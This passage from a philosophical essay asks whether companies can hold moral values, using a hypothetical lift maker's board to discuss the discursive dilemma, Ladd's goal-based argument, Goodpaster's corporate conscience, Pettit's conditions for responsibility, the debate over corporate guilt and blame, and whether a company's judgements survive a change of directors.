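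4. A group is *reducible*, meaning that we can explain its judgements through its members' attitudes, only if it meets systematicity.
5. So any group that violates systematicity is irreducible, and there may be many such groups.

Step 1 is a theorem, and step 3 follows logically from steps 1 and 2. Step 2 is a factual claim about real groups, and step 4 is a philosophical claim that the theorem does not support.

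Step 4 also seems false. The lift maker's premise-based procedure violates systematicity, but anyone who knows the rule, the procedure and what the three directors think of the doors can work out that the company will withhold the lift, so its judgement isn't mysterious. Alexander and Morley make the same general objection. They add that it is odd to demand systematicity of a group when individuals don't meet a similar standard, since what a person believes about one thing usually depends on how it fits with everything else they believe.

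List and Pettit's position is more modest than some of their phrases suggest. They accept that facts about a group depend on facts about individuals, and in a passage that Alexander and Morley quote, they call the autonomy of groups "epistemological rather than ontological in character". They mean that we would struggle to keep track of a group by following each of its members, not that the group contains something in addition to them.

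Even this modest view is enough to answer the ownership reading as it stands, because in the lift-door case the company's view is not what most of its directors think. The company's view does result from applying the rule and the procedure to the directors' opinions, as a critic might reply, but that means the judgement doesn't come only from the present directors. Other people may have written the rule and chosen the procedure, and under a different procedure the same three opinions would have led to a sale.

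### Do real boards fit the conditions?

Alexander and Morley test step 2 against the history of the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB), which writes accounting standards that more than a hundred countries have adopted. They draw on interviews with 21 people between 2009 and 2016, including 14 who had worked for the board or its predecessor.

Alexander and Morley argue that universal domain does not describe this board. Two men hand-picked its first fourteen members, and one of those members later wrote that they were mostly "of like mind". Many had worked together before, and the selection favoured fair value accounting, which measures what a company owns and owes at current market prices. The board still became polarised. Opponents called the strongest supporters of fair value "space cadets" and were called "dinosaurs" in return. Alexander and Morley think this polarisation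 also reduced the range of opinion, by removing the views in between. They point out that regulation narrows the range on company boards too. Under the UK Corporate Governance Code, for example, boards should have an audit committee with at least one member who has recent and relevant financial experience.

These are good reasons to doubt that boards contain every possible mixture of opinions, but the proof needs only one awkward mixture, and picking like-minded directors may not prevent it. A, B and C could have the same training, values and attitude to risk, and still disagree about a set of doors. Polarisation would protect a board better, because if every member held one of just two complete sets of views, the larger camp would win every vote, and its views would be consistent.

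The IASB also had trouble with collective rationality. It keeps a "conceptual framework" of definitions to make its standards consistent with each other. When it proposed a revised standard that defined a liability differently from the framework, critics noticed and the board withdrew the proposal. But it left in place a published standard that already used a very similar definition. Alexander and Morley attribute this to the limits of human attention, since nobody can think through every implication of so many pages of rules.

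Pettit can accept some inconsistency, because he asks only that a corporate body respond to evidence of it. The IASB passed that test in one case and failed it in the other. Alexander and Morley agree with him that groups ought to be consistent, but they are less sure that groups ought to be complete. A board may be wise to put off a hard decision in the hope that events will settle it, and a board that does so has no judgement on the matter.

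### How judges treat a divided court

Moen's objection about strategic voting is a particular problem for premise-based procedures, because A could save the sale by voting that the doors are harmless without believing it. A would have no reason to lie in a conclusion-based vote. But the minutes would record the insincere vote, and the risk that a lawyer might find it after an accident could be enough to keep many directors honest.

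The philosopher Abraham Roth offers a more general test. In a passage quoted in *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency*, he writes that we have reason to believe in group minds if the concept is indispensable to a theory that explains or predicts. The dilemma alone doesn't meet this standard. It shows that a group may have to choose between consistency and its members' opinions, but not whether we must think of the group as having a mind to understand what happens next.

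*What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* applies this test to the US Supreme Court. Lower courts follow the Court's reasons in similar cases, so they have to work out what those reasons were. This is difficult when a majority of the justices agree on a principle but not on the grounds for it. In the *Tidewater* case of 1949, five justices upheld a law that let residents of the District of Columbia sue people from Maryland in federal court. They split between two grounds, and neither had a majority.

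Later judges who regard the Court as one rational agent should treat the principle and its stated grounds as equally authoritative, while those who regard it as nine people who voted should rely more on the principle, since only the principle won a majority. Legal scholars had already found that divided decisions like these confuse lower courts, but the confusion may have arisen only because the questions were hard. The study therefore compares parts of the same decision.

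An earlier catalogue of 146 dilemmas, from decisions between 1946 and 2010, contained only five suitable cases, meaning ones in which a majority agreed on a principle. The researchers found eleven more by having an AI model search court records and checking its suggestions by hand. Two of the sixteen were too recent for the citation database. Another AI model classified each later citation of the remaining fourteen as positive, negative or neutral.

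In nine of the fourteen cases, later judges treated the majority's principle more favourably than the grounds in the leading opinion. They treated it less favourably in three and equally in two. Compared with the grounds in the concurring opinion, they treated the principle more favourably in eleven cases, less favourably in two and equally in one. Both differences were statistically significant (one-sided p-values of about 0.04 and 0.01) but small, about 0.03 points on the favourability score in the median case. Judges treated the principle more favourably than both sets of grounds in only seven cases, and a test of this joint claim gave a p-value of 0.073, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

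The researchers conclude that judges attribute the Court's decisions to the majority of its members and don't need a separate group mind to explain them. The evidence supports this only weakly. It may also have little bearing on companies, because courts can avoid a choice that other groups have to make. In a Canadian case that Rich and Knowlton describe, nine judges signed four separate opinions. The votes on the outcome decided who won, and the votes on the issues could still shape the law, so the court preserved both. But a city council deciding whether to close a road to cars must either close it or leave it open, and the lift maker's board is in the same position.

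The study also does not match Pettit's theory. He attributes minds to groups that impose consistency on themselves, which the Supreme Court does not do when it decides cases by counting votes on the outcome. A fairer test would examine a board that followed a premise-based procedure. If the lift maker's engineers treated the doors as dangerous and redesigned them, even though they knew that two directors disagreed, the board's official finding would help to explain what they did.

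### When several agents count as one

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) defines collective agency by behaviour alone, without considering reasons. On this definition, a group is a collective agent when we can successfully predict its behaviour by treating its joint actions as rational and goal-directed. The paper is mainly about whether several AI systems might combine into one agent without anyone intending it, but its criterion applies to any group.

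They state it using two causal models. The detailed model contains every member, what each one wants, and how each responds to the others. The simple model replaces the members with a single agent that has a single set of goals. To compare the models, we change something about the members in the detailed one, such as their preferences, and make a corresponding change to the agent in the simple one. If both models always predict the same group behaviour, the simple model is a valid *abstraction* of the detailed one, and we can treat the group as one agent without making false predictions.

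This condition would be too easy to satisfy on its own. Anything counts as rational if we suppose that it is indifferent between all outcomes, so even a stone could be an agent that is indifferent to where it lies. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call an agent non-trivial only if it would behave differently in some other circumstances.

They tested the idea in a simulation of five countries with 1,000 citizens between them, who voted on how much their own country should pollute. Each citizen benefited from some pollution at home and suffered from the world total. The researchers changed the citizens' preferences, as a tax or an advocacy campaign might, and tried to predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as one agent. Their baseline was the error from assuming that pollution would not change.

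Treating countries as agents reduced the prediction error by 88.6% when each country adopted the median of its citizens' votes. The error fell by 95% under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, which charges voters for the effects of their votes on others to give them a reason to vote honestly. But when a random citizen decided for each country, the predictions were 9.3% worse than the baseline. Jørgensen and colleagues chose a simple model over a realistic one, so we can't infer from these figures how real countries behave. But the results show that changing how the same people make decisions can affect whether it is useful to treat them as one agent.

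By this criterion, a group can be an agent without disagreeing with its members. A country that adopts the median vote pollutes exactly as much as its middle voter asked for, and it still behaves like an agent. A lift maker whose directors agreed about everything could be an agent too. An individualist could accept this, because the goals of the single agent in the simulation are calculated from the citizens' preferences. The discursive dilemma is still needed to show that a company can reach a judgement its directors do not hold.

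### How often would a board face a dilemma?

Nobody seems to know how often discursive dilemmas arise on company boards, but there are reasons to think they are uncommon. Suppose A, B and C each decided at random whether the fault is serious and whether it is likely, with all four combinations of answers equally probable. Their views could then combine in 64 ways, and only six of these, about 9%, would produce the pattern in the table. Real directors read the same reports and listen to each other, so the true figure is probably lower.

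List (2002) proved in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* that the paradox also disappears if the members' views meet a condition called *unidimensional alignment*. This means we can line up the members so that, on every question, all those who say yes stand to one side of all those who say no. The person in the middle is then in the majority on every question, so the majority's judgements are consistent if that person's are.

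If the lift maker's directors differed only in how cautious they were, they would line up in this way. The most cautious would think the fault both serious and likely, the next only serious, and the boldest neither. In the table, however, each director disagrees with the other two on one question. B alone thinks the fault isn't serious, A alone thinks it isn't likely, and C alone wants to withhold the lift. These directors can't be lined up, because all three would have to stand at an end of the line and there are only two ends.

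Even the US Supreme Court, with nine strong-minded members who publish their reasons, produced only about two dilemmas a year in the catalogue of 146. Boards usually have less opportunity to produce one, because many talk until everyone can support the same decision and then vote only to make it official. The directors may want to sell the lift for different reasons and never vote on those reasons. Pettit accepts that a group like this can escape the dilemma on a single occasion, but he expects its earlier decisions to lead it into one eventually.

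Other boards defer to a strong chief executive. On Pettit's own account of groups with a single spokesperson, such a company's judgements are its leader's. The ownership reading may therefore be right about a lift maker whose founder decides everything, but wrong about one whose board votes on reasons and abides by the result.

Even without a divided board, a company can reach a conclusion that its directors would not have reached themselves. Pettit mentions that a group can give different questions to different committees. At the lift maker, a medical panel might decide whether a fault could injure anyone, and a testing department might decide whether it is likely to occur. If both answer yes, the rule blocks the sale, although neither has considered whether to sell the lift and the directors might have allowed it. Large companies routinely divide their work like this, so it may make a company's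 judgements differ from its directors' opinions more often than split board votes do.

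## Can a company care about a moral reason, or only pursue its goals?

When the lift maker's medical panel and its testing department together block a sale, the company has reached a conclusion that may not be held by any of its directors. But the finding that a fault is serious and likely is a factual judgement, like a finding about the price of steel. To hold safety as a moral value, the company must also treat danger to passengers as a reason in its own right. More demanding accounts of valuing also require it to respond with something like dread, relief or guilt. Some philosophers accept that companies make decisions but think companies can do neither of these things.

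### Ladd's argument from goals

The American philosopher John Ladd gave the classic argument for this view in *Morality and the Ideal of Rationality in Formal Organizations* (1970). He was writing about armies and government departments as well as companies, and his argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A decision belongs to an organisation, and not to the official who makes it, only if the official makes it for the sake of the organisation's goals.
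2. So the only considerations that can properly count in the decision are those that bear on how well each option serves the goals.
3. The wrongness of lying to people or injuring them does not in itself bear on a goal such as selling lifts.
4. So an organisation cannot act on moral reasons.

Morality can still affect what the organisation does, but only indirectly. It can be a constraint, when a law or a boycott makes lying expensive. Ladd called such facts "limiting operating conditions". It can also be a means, when a reputation for honesty attracts customers. In both cases, the managers are responding to how other people would react to a lie rather than to the fact that it is a lie.

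Ladd thought it made no more sense to expect honesty or sympathy from an organisation than from a machine. He did not welcome this conclusion. He thought the conflict between the organisational ideal and ordinary morality was one source of alienation in industrial society, since people who work for organisations have to live by both.

Saying that the lift maker could adopt honesty as one of its goals only partly answers Ladd, because a goal is something to get more of. If honest brochures were a goal like market share, a manager could defend a lie today by saying that the proceeds would pay for three honest brochures next year. People who value honesty don't usually reason like that.

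The lift maker's rule on faults is a better counterexample because it isn't a goal. It bars the company from selling certain lifts, however much a sale would help the company reach its goals. Ladd could call the rule one more operating condition, but he introduced that label for pressures such as laws and boycotts, and the company's own board made this rule. If everything that isn't a goal counts as an operating condition, then step 2 is true by definition and we learn nothing about companies from it. Ladd may still have accurately described the way many managers learn to think.

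### A conscience made of procedures

Kenneth Goodpaster and John Matthews replied to this view in their 1982 *Harvard Business Review* article *Can a Corporation Have a Conscience?* A College of Charleston teaching outline, *Kenneth Goodpaster and John Matthews*, summarises their opening case. Weston, the chief executive of a steel company, worked as a private citizen to desegregate his city's police force and local government. His company removed barriers to equal job opportunity inside its plants, but he refused to use its economic power to press banks, suppliers and the local government for civil rights. Goodpaster and Matthews thought this was a double standard. They held that a company, like a person, should be honest, courageous, considerate and sympathetic, the qualities Ladd had said we could not expect of it.

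Goodpaster and Matthews described three ways to make companies behave well. Competition may turn self-interest to the common good, the government may impose rules, or managers may exercise moral judgement. Ladd's argument allows only the first two, which both place morality outside the company. Goodpaster and Matthews thought all three were necessary. Some critics feared that powerful companies might back the wrong cause. They replied that a company's power has effects even when it isn't used, so staying out of a moral dispute is also a moral decision.

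In *The Concept of Corporate Responsibility* (1983), Goodpaster worked out what a corporate conscience would consist of by starting with responsible individuals. They pursue their own purposes carefully, which he called rationality, and consider other people's perspectives for those people's own sake, which he called respect. He then looked for corporate counterparts to four stages a responsible person goes through from thought to action.

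He illustrated the stages with the Ford Pinto. Three girls died in Indiana in 1978 when a van hit their Pinto from behind and it exploded, and the state prosecuted Ford for reckless homicide. The jury acquitted the company, but the accusation helps to show where a corporate conscience might fail. The first stage is *perception*, which fails if nobody collects crash data or if the data never reach the decision-makers. The second is *moral reasoning*, which fails if the decision-makers have the data but consider only the cost of a repair. The third is *coordination*, the attempt to find a design that is both safe and competitive, which fails if the company too readily trades one for the other. The last is *implementation*, which would have failed if Ford's managers had decided to redesign the fuel system but never made sure that the factory did it.

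Goodpaster concluded that a conscientious chief executive does not automatically produce a conscientious company, because incentives, habits and production processes shape what the company does. If he is right, replacing the chief executive does not necessarily remove the company's conscience either.

However, a company could pass through all four stages without caring about anyone. Even if the lift maker feared only lawsuits, it would collect accident reports, weigh the risks, look for a cheap and safe design and check that the factory built it. Goodpaster saw this problem in individuals, remarking that most people would be uneasy about someone who said they were honest because "it really pays off".

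### Judging and controlling

In *Corporations and Morality* (1982), Thomas Donaldson argued that having intentions, which Peter French had considered sufficient, does not make a company a moral agent. A cat crouching by a mousehole intends to catch the mouse, but nobody blames it for cruelty. Donaldson proposed that a company must also be able to use moral reasons in making decisions, and that its decision-making must be able to control the structure of its policies and rules as well as its particular acts.

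The second condition distinguishes a company from a machine with a fixed program. Suppose one of the lift maker's models shudders so badly that elderly passengers take the stairs instead, and some of them fall. The rule on faults does not block its sale, because the lift itself injures nobody. A machine running the rule would keep approving the model, but a company that meets Donaldson's condition could notice that the rule was failing to protect people and rewrite it.

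Pettit sets three conditions for an agent to be fit to be held responsible. The agent must face a choice that matters, be in a position to judge the options by standards that people generally share, and be able to choose what that judgement requires *because* the judgement requires it. Pettit thinks companies meet all three, since they routinely make decisions that affect people's welfare, can form judgements about what is right, and can let those judgements constrain what they do.

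Pettit says a company that pleads it cannot tell right from wrong commits a *performative contradiction*, meaning that making the claim shows it to be false. To say that it cannot judge whether selling toxic food is wrong, the company would need to understand what "wrong" means. If the company instead pleads that it can judge but cannot control its staff, Pettit replies that most companies have the resources to set up whatever discipline they need.

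The charge of contradiction does not apply to Ladd, because he is not a company and can consistently say that companies cannot judge. Using a moral word also does not prove that the speaker understands it, since a recorded message can contain the word "wrong". So Pettit still needs his earlier argument that companies are *conversable*, meaning that they use words to commit themselves and not merely to make sounds or give reports.

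That argument depends on a distinction between reporting an attitude and avowing it. If I guess at a friend's intentions and turn out to be wrong, I can say that the evidence misled me. If I tell you that I intend to come to your party and don't turn up, I cannot plausibly say that I was mistaken about my intention, only that I changed my mind or that something prevented me. Giving up the excuse of having been mistaken makes my word more valuable to other people, because I have more to lose by breaking it.

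Pettit thinks that a company's authorised spokespeople avow attitudes on its behalf in this way. When officers sign a loan, shareholders cannot later say that the officers misread the company's intentions. If the lift maker's chair tells customers that the company puts safety first, and the company then sells a lift with a cracked bracket, the chair cannot say that the company was wrong about its own values. But the chair could say that the company had changed its mind, which companies do all the time according to the continuity objection. Pettit notes that a promise rules out this excuse too, but a values statement is usually much vaguer than a promise.

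### Would the company have done it anyway?

Kendy Hess, a philosopher who argues that companies can be moral agents without being conscious, offers a counterfactual test for the word "because" in Pettit's last condition. To find out whether a company acted from a moral reason, we ask whether it would have acted differently if the reason had been absent.

The test is hardest to apply when honesty also pays. Suppose the lift maker's brochure says that a cable lasts ten years, new tests show that it lasts eight, and the company publishes a correction. Customers admire its candour and buy more lifts. The test requires us to remove the moral reason for the correction but keep the commercial one. So imagine that every buyer already knew the true figure from a safety register, so the brochure misled nobody, but a correction would have won just as much admiration. If the lift maker would still have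 published it, the moral reason made no difference to its decision.

Yet this might be unfair to the lift maker. A thoroughly honest person may also enjoy being admired, and may do something for the admiration alone when honesty doesn't require it. In the original case, either reason would have been enough for such a person, so they would still have acted if one were removed. The simple test would then imply that they acted from neither reason. Comparing four situations shows the difference.

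| | A company that is honest only for profit | A company that holds honesty as a moral value |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers would be misled, and a correction pays | Corrects the brochure | Corrects the brochure |
| Buyers would be misled, and a correction costs money | Leaves it alone | Corrects it, unless something weightier prevents it |
| Buyers already know, and a correction pays | Corrects the brochure | May correct it for the sake of sales |
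| Buyers already know, and a correction costs money | Leaves it alone | May leave it alone |

The two companies need not act differently unless silence would mislead buyers and honesty costs money. So, alongside Hess's question, we should ask whether the company would still have told the truth if it had gained nothing by it. Even a company that holds honesty as a moral value might sometimes stay silent, since moral reasons can be outweighed, but it should not stay silent every time honesty is expensive.

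This is difficult to check. A correction that loses an order this year may protect the company's reputation for the next twenty years, so a patient company that cared only about profit would often publish it too. The best evidence would come from decisions that the directors believed nobody would ever discover. These decisions are the least likely to leave a public record, although minutes and internal emails might show what the directors expected.

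A costly act can also have a bad motive. *Corporate Moral Credit* (2023) distinguishes deserving praise from deserving moral credit, and says that an act done from the wrong motives may still deserve praise, perhaps because it took an extraordinary sacrifice. The lift maker might correct its false figure, despite heavy losses, because it knows that a rival has printed the same figure and will suffer more.

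A company's motive for being honest can matter even when passengers get the same brochure. Goodpaster quotes the moral philosopher William Frankena, who thought that well-motivated people were likely to do more right in the long run than people who do right only because it suits their other ends. The same reasoning applies to companies. A customer who can't inspect a cable has good reason to prefer a maker whose honesty doesn't depend on the price.

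An automatic brake would pass both counterfactual tests. It stops the lift only when the cable slips, and does so whatever the owner stands to gain. Nobody thinks the brake cares about passengers. Donaldson's second condition excludes it because it cannot reconsider its rules. Some philosophers think the brake also lacks something more basic, and that companies lack it too.

### Does blame need someone who can feel it?

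The legal scholar Amy Sepinwall argues that nobody can properly blame a company, because it cannot feel guilt. Morrison, Mota and Wilhelm summarise her reasoning in *Relationships, Authority, and Reasons*. People who blame a wrongdoer want the wrongdoer to feel guilty, and guilt leads people to change because it is unpleasant. A company cannot feel anything unpleasant, so Sepinwall concludes that even if it is a moral agent, "it is not an appropriate target for blame".

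The philosopher David Shoemaker accepts that something in a company could play the part of guilt, but not of remorse, which he describes as painfully acknowledging what you did to someone from that person's point of view. Angry people want remorse before they forgive, so he concludes that a company can be blameworthy but cannot be a proper target of angry blame.

If either of them is right, the lift maker will struggle to meet the two emotional elements in Samuel Scheffler's account of valuing.

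Gunnar Björnsson and Kendy Hess replied in *Corporate Crocodile Tears?* (2017) that functional equivalents of guilt and indignation are enough. A functional equivalent is a state that has the same effects as an emotion, whether or not anyone feels it. Guilt draws a person's attention to a wrong they have done, makes it hard to put aside, and moves them to apologise, make amends and behave differently. A company can have arrangements that produce these effects. As Morrison and colleagues report, Björnsson and Hess require that the company understand what it is being blamed for and respond for reasons other than its own advantage.

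Suppose a faulty bracket breaks a passenger's leg. The lift maker's safety committee keeps the case open until someone establishes what went wrong, the company admits its fault and pays without waiting for a lawsuit, and the engineers redesign the bracket. When a supplier is later caught forging safety certificates, the company protests and ends the contract, even though the steel was cheap. These responses function like guilt and indignation. The company can even have a counterpart to the sense that an emotion is deserved, if it investigates each accusation and refuses to apologise for an accident it did not cause. Manuel Velasquez would say that the company's guilt is only "as if" guilt.

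The disagreement depends on why the pain of guilt matters. If it matters because it makes wrongdoers change, then anything else that reliably makes a company change can replace it, and Sepinwall's argument is weak, but nothing can replace it if it matters because wrongdoers deserve to suffer. Morrison and colleagues similarly ask whether the punitive side of blame is part of blame itself or just one of its useful effects. They concede that if it is part of blame, Sepinwall has a strong argument against corporate moral agency.

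When executives feel guilty on their company's behalf, their guilt might show only that they are decent people, not that the company feels anything. Hikari Kimura, for example, apparently felt guilty when he apologised to James Murphy on behalf of Mitsubishi, though he had no personal part in what happened at the mine.

### Answering to other people

Morrison and colleagues shift attention from what goes on inside a company to how it deals with the people it affects. They begin with David Dao, a 69-year-old doctor who was badly injured in 2017 when he was dragged off a United Airlines flight. United first tried to blame him. The next day, Twitter users mentioned the airline 1.2 million times, eleven times as often as during a controversy two weeks earlier over its decision to bar two girls for wearing leggings. Morrison and colleagues are most struck by how angry people became when United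 denied responsibility. People seem to have expected the company to answer them.

The account draws on P. F. Strawson's 1962 essay *Freedom and Resentment*, which treats resentment, indignation and guilt as natural responses to the good or ill will that people show each other. It also draws on Stephen Darwall's book *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006), which is about the authority people have to make claims on one another. From these works, Morrison and colleagues derive three conditions that together are necessary and sufficient for a company to be a moral agent:

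- **Attitude.** It must be possible for others to form attitudes such as resentment towards the company.
- **Address.** Expressing such an attitude to the company must be able to start a dialogue with it.
- **Authority.** The company must be able to treat others as sources of moral reasons, give their claims weight in its deliberation, and respond appropriately.

The last condition is the most important. Suppose Jane tells John that he is harassing her. For Darwall, she is both informing him of a harm and making a claim on him that she is entitled to make. Her claim gives John a new reason to stop, separate from any belief he has that harassment is bad for people in general. He doesn't have to do whatever she asks, but he owes her a justification or an apology.

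This makes Ladd's worry clearer. When an injured passenger writes to the lift maker, the letter may go to a department that estimates the chance of a lawsuit and offers the smallest sum that will keep the passenger quiet. In that case, the company has treated the complaint as an operating condition. If the letter instead goes to people who ask whether the passenger is right, and who can have the lift redesigned if so, the company has treated the passenger as someone with a claim on it.

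Morrison and colleagues therefore think that a company can be a moral agent only if people have a forum in which to address it and that forum is connected to the company's formal decisions. Moral agency then depends partly on policy, because a board can create or close such a forum. They do not claim that any actual company meets all three conditions.

One reply to Sepinwall and Shoemaker is that blame depends on the blamer's feelings, and not necessarily on the target's. On Shoemaker's own account, some autistic people cannot empathise in the usual way but work out what morality requires by other routes and act on it. Psychopaths can hold a conversation and attract plenty of anger, but they do not recognise anyone's authority to make claims on them. On this argument, a moral agent is someone who recognises other people's authority, whether or not they have the standard emotions.

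The comparison between corporations and autistic people is weaker than it looks, because someone who doesn't empathise in the usual way still has feelings and can be hurt or ashamed. The example shows that moral agency doesn't require one particular emotional capacity, but not that it can exist without any feeling.

Shoemaker also worries that if an apology has no feeling behind it, the angry person can never be sure that it is sincere. Morrison and colleagues point out that nobody can be sure of this with human beings either, and that the best anyone can hope for is a credible signal. But a better signal would settle only whether a person feels remorse on a particular occasion, and our doubt about a company is whether it could ever feel remorse at all. Still, Morrison and colleagues note that Shoemaker allows at the end of his article that a credible signal from a company is at least plausible.

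### If a company can do wrong, can we wrong it?

Some philosophers worry about treating companies too much like people. If the lift maker can judge, act on moral reasons and feel something like guilt, perhaps people could wrong it by overriding its wishes or closing it down. *Zombies Incorporated* quotes Hess's summary of an old objection of this kind: if companies are moral agents, they are persons, and if they are persons, they have significant rights of the kind reserved for human beings. It is absurd that companies would have such rights, the objection concludes, so they are not moral agents. Hess avoids this conclusion by denying that every moral agent is a person.

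*Zombies Incorporated* rebuilds the objection without mentioning persons. It defines a *standard agent* as an agent with the same type of psychology and mental states as a human being. We owe standard agents an important kind of moral concern that we do not owe companies, so companies are not standard agents.

The second premise relies on three comparisons. First, most people think it would be wrong to deny an adult the vote, but few think companies should be able to vote. In the second, a president must settle a pay dispute between workers, who want a better standard of living, and employers, whose companies want to invest. Either outcome would satisfy desires to the same degree, and nothing else important depends on it. *Zombies Incorporated* says that the president should obviously side with the workers. Third, it would be monstrous to kill a man for driving a gas-guzzling car and spreading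 falsehoods about the climate, but it could be reasonable to shut down a coal company that did the same amount of damage.

Other philosophers accept the conclusion that this argument treats as absurd. Kenneth Silver argued in 2019 that companies are both moral agents and moral patients, but that they may be too different from human beings to deserve many of the rights we hold dear. A company might care about the security of its assets but not about life or autonomy. Eric Schwitzgebel had gone further in 2015, arguing that if materialism is true, the United States is probably conscious. John Hasnas argued that if companies are agents of the kind Pettit describes, they ought to have the vote, and that readers may take this either as a refutation of Pettit or as a reason to let companies vote.

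*Zombies Incorporated* replies to Silver that people may treat companies worse than human beings, not just differently. The reply is convincing for the coal company, since closing it would be a harsh penalty even judged by what companies are supposed to care about. It is less clear for the vote, because there is another reason not to give companies votes, which is that one person could set up a thousand companies and so control a thousand votes.

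Ladd held that organisations have no moral rights, so coercing them is not wrong in the way that coercing a person is. Goodpaster later took a more moderate view in *Times of Insight* (2022). He thinks that companies can be victims, for example of boycotts, and deserve some moral consideration, as animals do, but not the same rights as people. He also cites US Supreme Court decisions that gave companies rights to property and free speech. But these legal rights are weak evidence that companies deserve moral consideration, for the same reason that legal personhood does not settle whether they have values.

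*Zombies Incorporated* argues that companies resemble the zombies of philosophical thought experiments, which behave just like people but have no experiences. It holds that a real mental state, even if it is sometimes unconscious, must be one that its owner could experience. It concludes that companies have only imitations of beliefs and desires, because they have no experiences.

This diagnosis threatens corporate values much more than does the argument it is meant to explain. The argument shows at most that companies are not agents of the human type, and the lift maker could lack that kind of agency and still judge safety to be morally important. A defender of corporate values can agree that companies have no experiences and say this is why we owe them so little. Jon Garthoff's view has this form, since he bases obligations on reasoning and moral standing on consciousness. To rule out values,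 *Zombies Incorporated* needs the extra claim that a mental state must be something its subject could experience. Anyone who defines beliefs by what they do will reject that claim.

*Zombies Incorporated* suggests that we keep blaming companies for practical reasons, partly as a bluff, because blame may help them to behave better. Darwall's work suggests a difficulty with this. He says that wanting to believe something is the wrong kind of reason for believing it, and the same applies to resentment. If I act resentful only because it will get results, I do not really resent anyone. An injured passenger who thought the lift maker was a zombie could still shout at it, but this would be closer to training a dog than to resenting someone.

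### What people say about corporate minds

*Zombies Incorporated* gives its comparisons extra weight because so many people share them. Psychologists and philosophers have tested some related intuitions with surveys.

In *Intuitions about Consciousness* (2008), Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz asked people to rate how natural or weird sentences sounded, including some about a company called Acme Corporation. People found it natural to say that Acme intended to release a new product or wanted to change its image, but much stranger to say that it was getting depressed or experiencing great joy. The study also compared sentences about similar emotions with and without the word "feeling". It sounded acceptable to say that Acme was upset about a court's ruling, but not that it was feeling upset. Knobe and Prinz concluded that people readily attribute intentions and beliefs to groups, but not conscious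 experiences.

The comparison between being upset and feeling upset was flawed because only the first sentence said what Acme was upset about. Adam Arico showed in 2010 that people found sentences about a group's feelings more acceptable when the sentences included this kind of detail. Some of the original gap may therefore have come from the difference in wording rather than from a belief that companies cannot feel.

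The finding may also depend on culture. In a 2010 study, Bryce Huebner, Michael Bruno and Hagop Sarkissian found that people in the United States and Hong Kong were not equally reluctant to attribute experiences to groups. They argued that philosophers should not treat the intuition that groups cannot be conscious as universal common sense. Their result weakens the appeal to widely shared intuitions in *Zombies Incorporated*, although it concerns a different intuition from those about voting and punishment.

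The half of the result that seems to support corporate agency is also open to challenge. In a 2013 paper, Mark Phelan, Arico and Shaun Nichols presented evidence that when people say a group believes or wants something, they often mean that its members do. If so, people who find it natural to say "Acme intends to release a product" may not be attributing an intention to Acme itself, and their answers fit French's view and the view that corporate intentions are shorthand for members' intentions equally well.

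Tage Rai and Daniel Diermeier found in *Corporations Are Cyborgs* (2015) that companies aroused anger when they did wrong but little sympathy when they were victims. They traced the difference to people's belief that companies can think but cannot feel, which is close to Garthoff's position. The finding also suggests that ordinary people don't share Sepinwall's view that only something with feelings can fittingly be blamed, though they may be mistaken, or may be angry with the managers rather than the company.

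Participants in these experiments weren't asked directly about moral values. Researchers could describe a lift maker that loses a large order by correcting its brochure, and ask participants whether the company values honesty. They could then tell half the participants that every director had privately wanted to keep quiet, but the company's rules required the correction. If those participants' answers hardly changed, that would be evidence that people sometimes attribute values to the company itself and not just to whoever is running it.

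## Does a company's judgement survive a change of board?

A company's rules may require it to publish a correction even when every director would rather keep the error quiet. But those directors, or their replacements, can usually repeal the rules. This is the basis for the stability reading of the continuity objection, on which a company does make judgements, but they change too easily to amount to a value. To answer it, we need to know whether a judgement that the lift maker reached years ago can still count in its decisions when different people are voting.

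### How old decisions bear on new ones

Pettit argues that a company's judgement can survive a change of board, and that any group with a purpose will come under pressure to let its judgements persist. To pursue a purpose, a group has to form views about its opportunities and how best to use them. It usually does this by discussion, so over time it builds up a record of judgements. Sooner or later it faces a question to which only one answer fits that record. This creates a discursive dilemma spread over months or years, in which the group can vote freely and risk contradicting its earlier judgements, or follow the record and risk overruling its current members.

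Suppose a political party has three members, Ines, Omar and Ruth, whose opinions stay the same all year. In March, a majority votes not to raise taxes if the party wins power. In June, a majority votes to raise defence spending. In September, the party has to decide whether to raise other spending too.

| | Raise taxes? (March) | Raise defence spending? (June) | Raise other spending? (September) |
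|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | No | Yes | No, cut it |
| Omar | No | No, cut it | Yes |
| Ruth | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | No | Yes | Yes |

Each member's budget balances, as long as the party rules out borrowing, which Pettit seems to assume. Ines would cut other programmes to pay for defence, Omar would cut defence to pay for other programmes, and Ruth would raise taxes. But majority votes on each issue would commit the party to spending more on everything without raising taxes.

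Pettit says that a party with an inconsistent programme would be a laughing-stock, so its votes in March and June will normally have to settle the question in September. It may occasionally go back on an earlier vote, but if it did so whenever that vote was inconvenient, nobody could take its announcements seriously. Pettit contrasts the party with the general public. Polls may show that most people want lower taxes and higher spending, but nobody can accuse the public of going back on its word, because the public never undertook to be consistent.

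The order of the votes matters too. If the party settles taxes and defence first, it ends up with Ines's budget. If it settles taxes and other spending first, it has to cut defence, as Omar wants. If it settles both kinds of spending first, it has to raise taxes, as Ruth wants. The same three people with the same opinions could produce three different programmes, so nobody could work out the party's commitments from its members' present opinions alone. Whoever sets the order therefore has a lot of power, the kind of individual control that Lars Moen emphasises.

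The party's members stay the same in this example, but the argument doesn't depend on that. If Ines and Omar left in July, voters would still expect the party to keep its promise on tax. In *Five elements of group agency* (2023), Pettit says that a group gains the ability to make and honour commitments by organising itself, with an authorised spokesperson or a voice that its members construct.

A company is under less pressure to be consistent when its judgements are private. The lift maker's customers never see its minutes, so the board could contradict its past judgements without public ridicule. Its engineers would notice, and the company would waste money if its testing department kept holding back lifts that the sales department had promised to deliver. But a company might sell lifts profitably for years while ignoring its own safety findings. So Pettit's argument shows that a company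 must stick to enough of its past judgements to get things done and keep people's trust, but not that these must include its judgements about safety.

### Two new directors and an old finding

Suppose the lift maker's board used a premise-based procedure to decide about the doors that close too early. Its minutes therefore record its finding that the fault is serious and likely, and the lifts stay in the warehouse under the rule. Directors A and B then retire, leaving only C from the old board. Their successors, D and E, want to sell the lifts.

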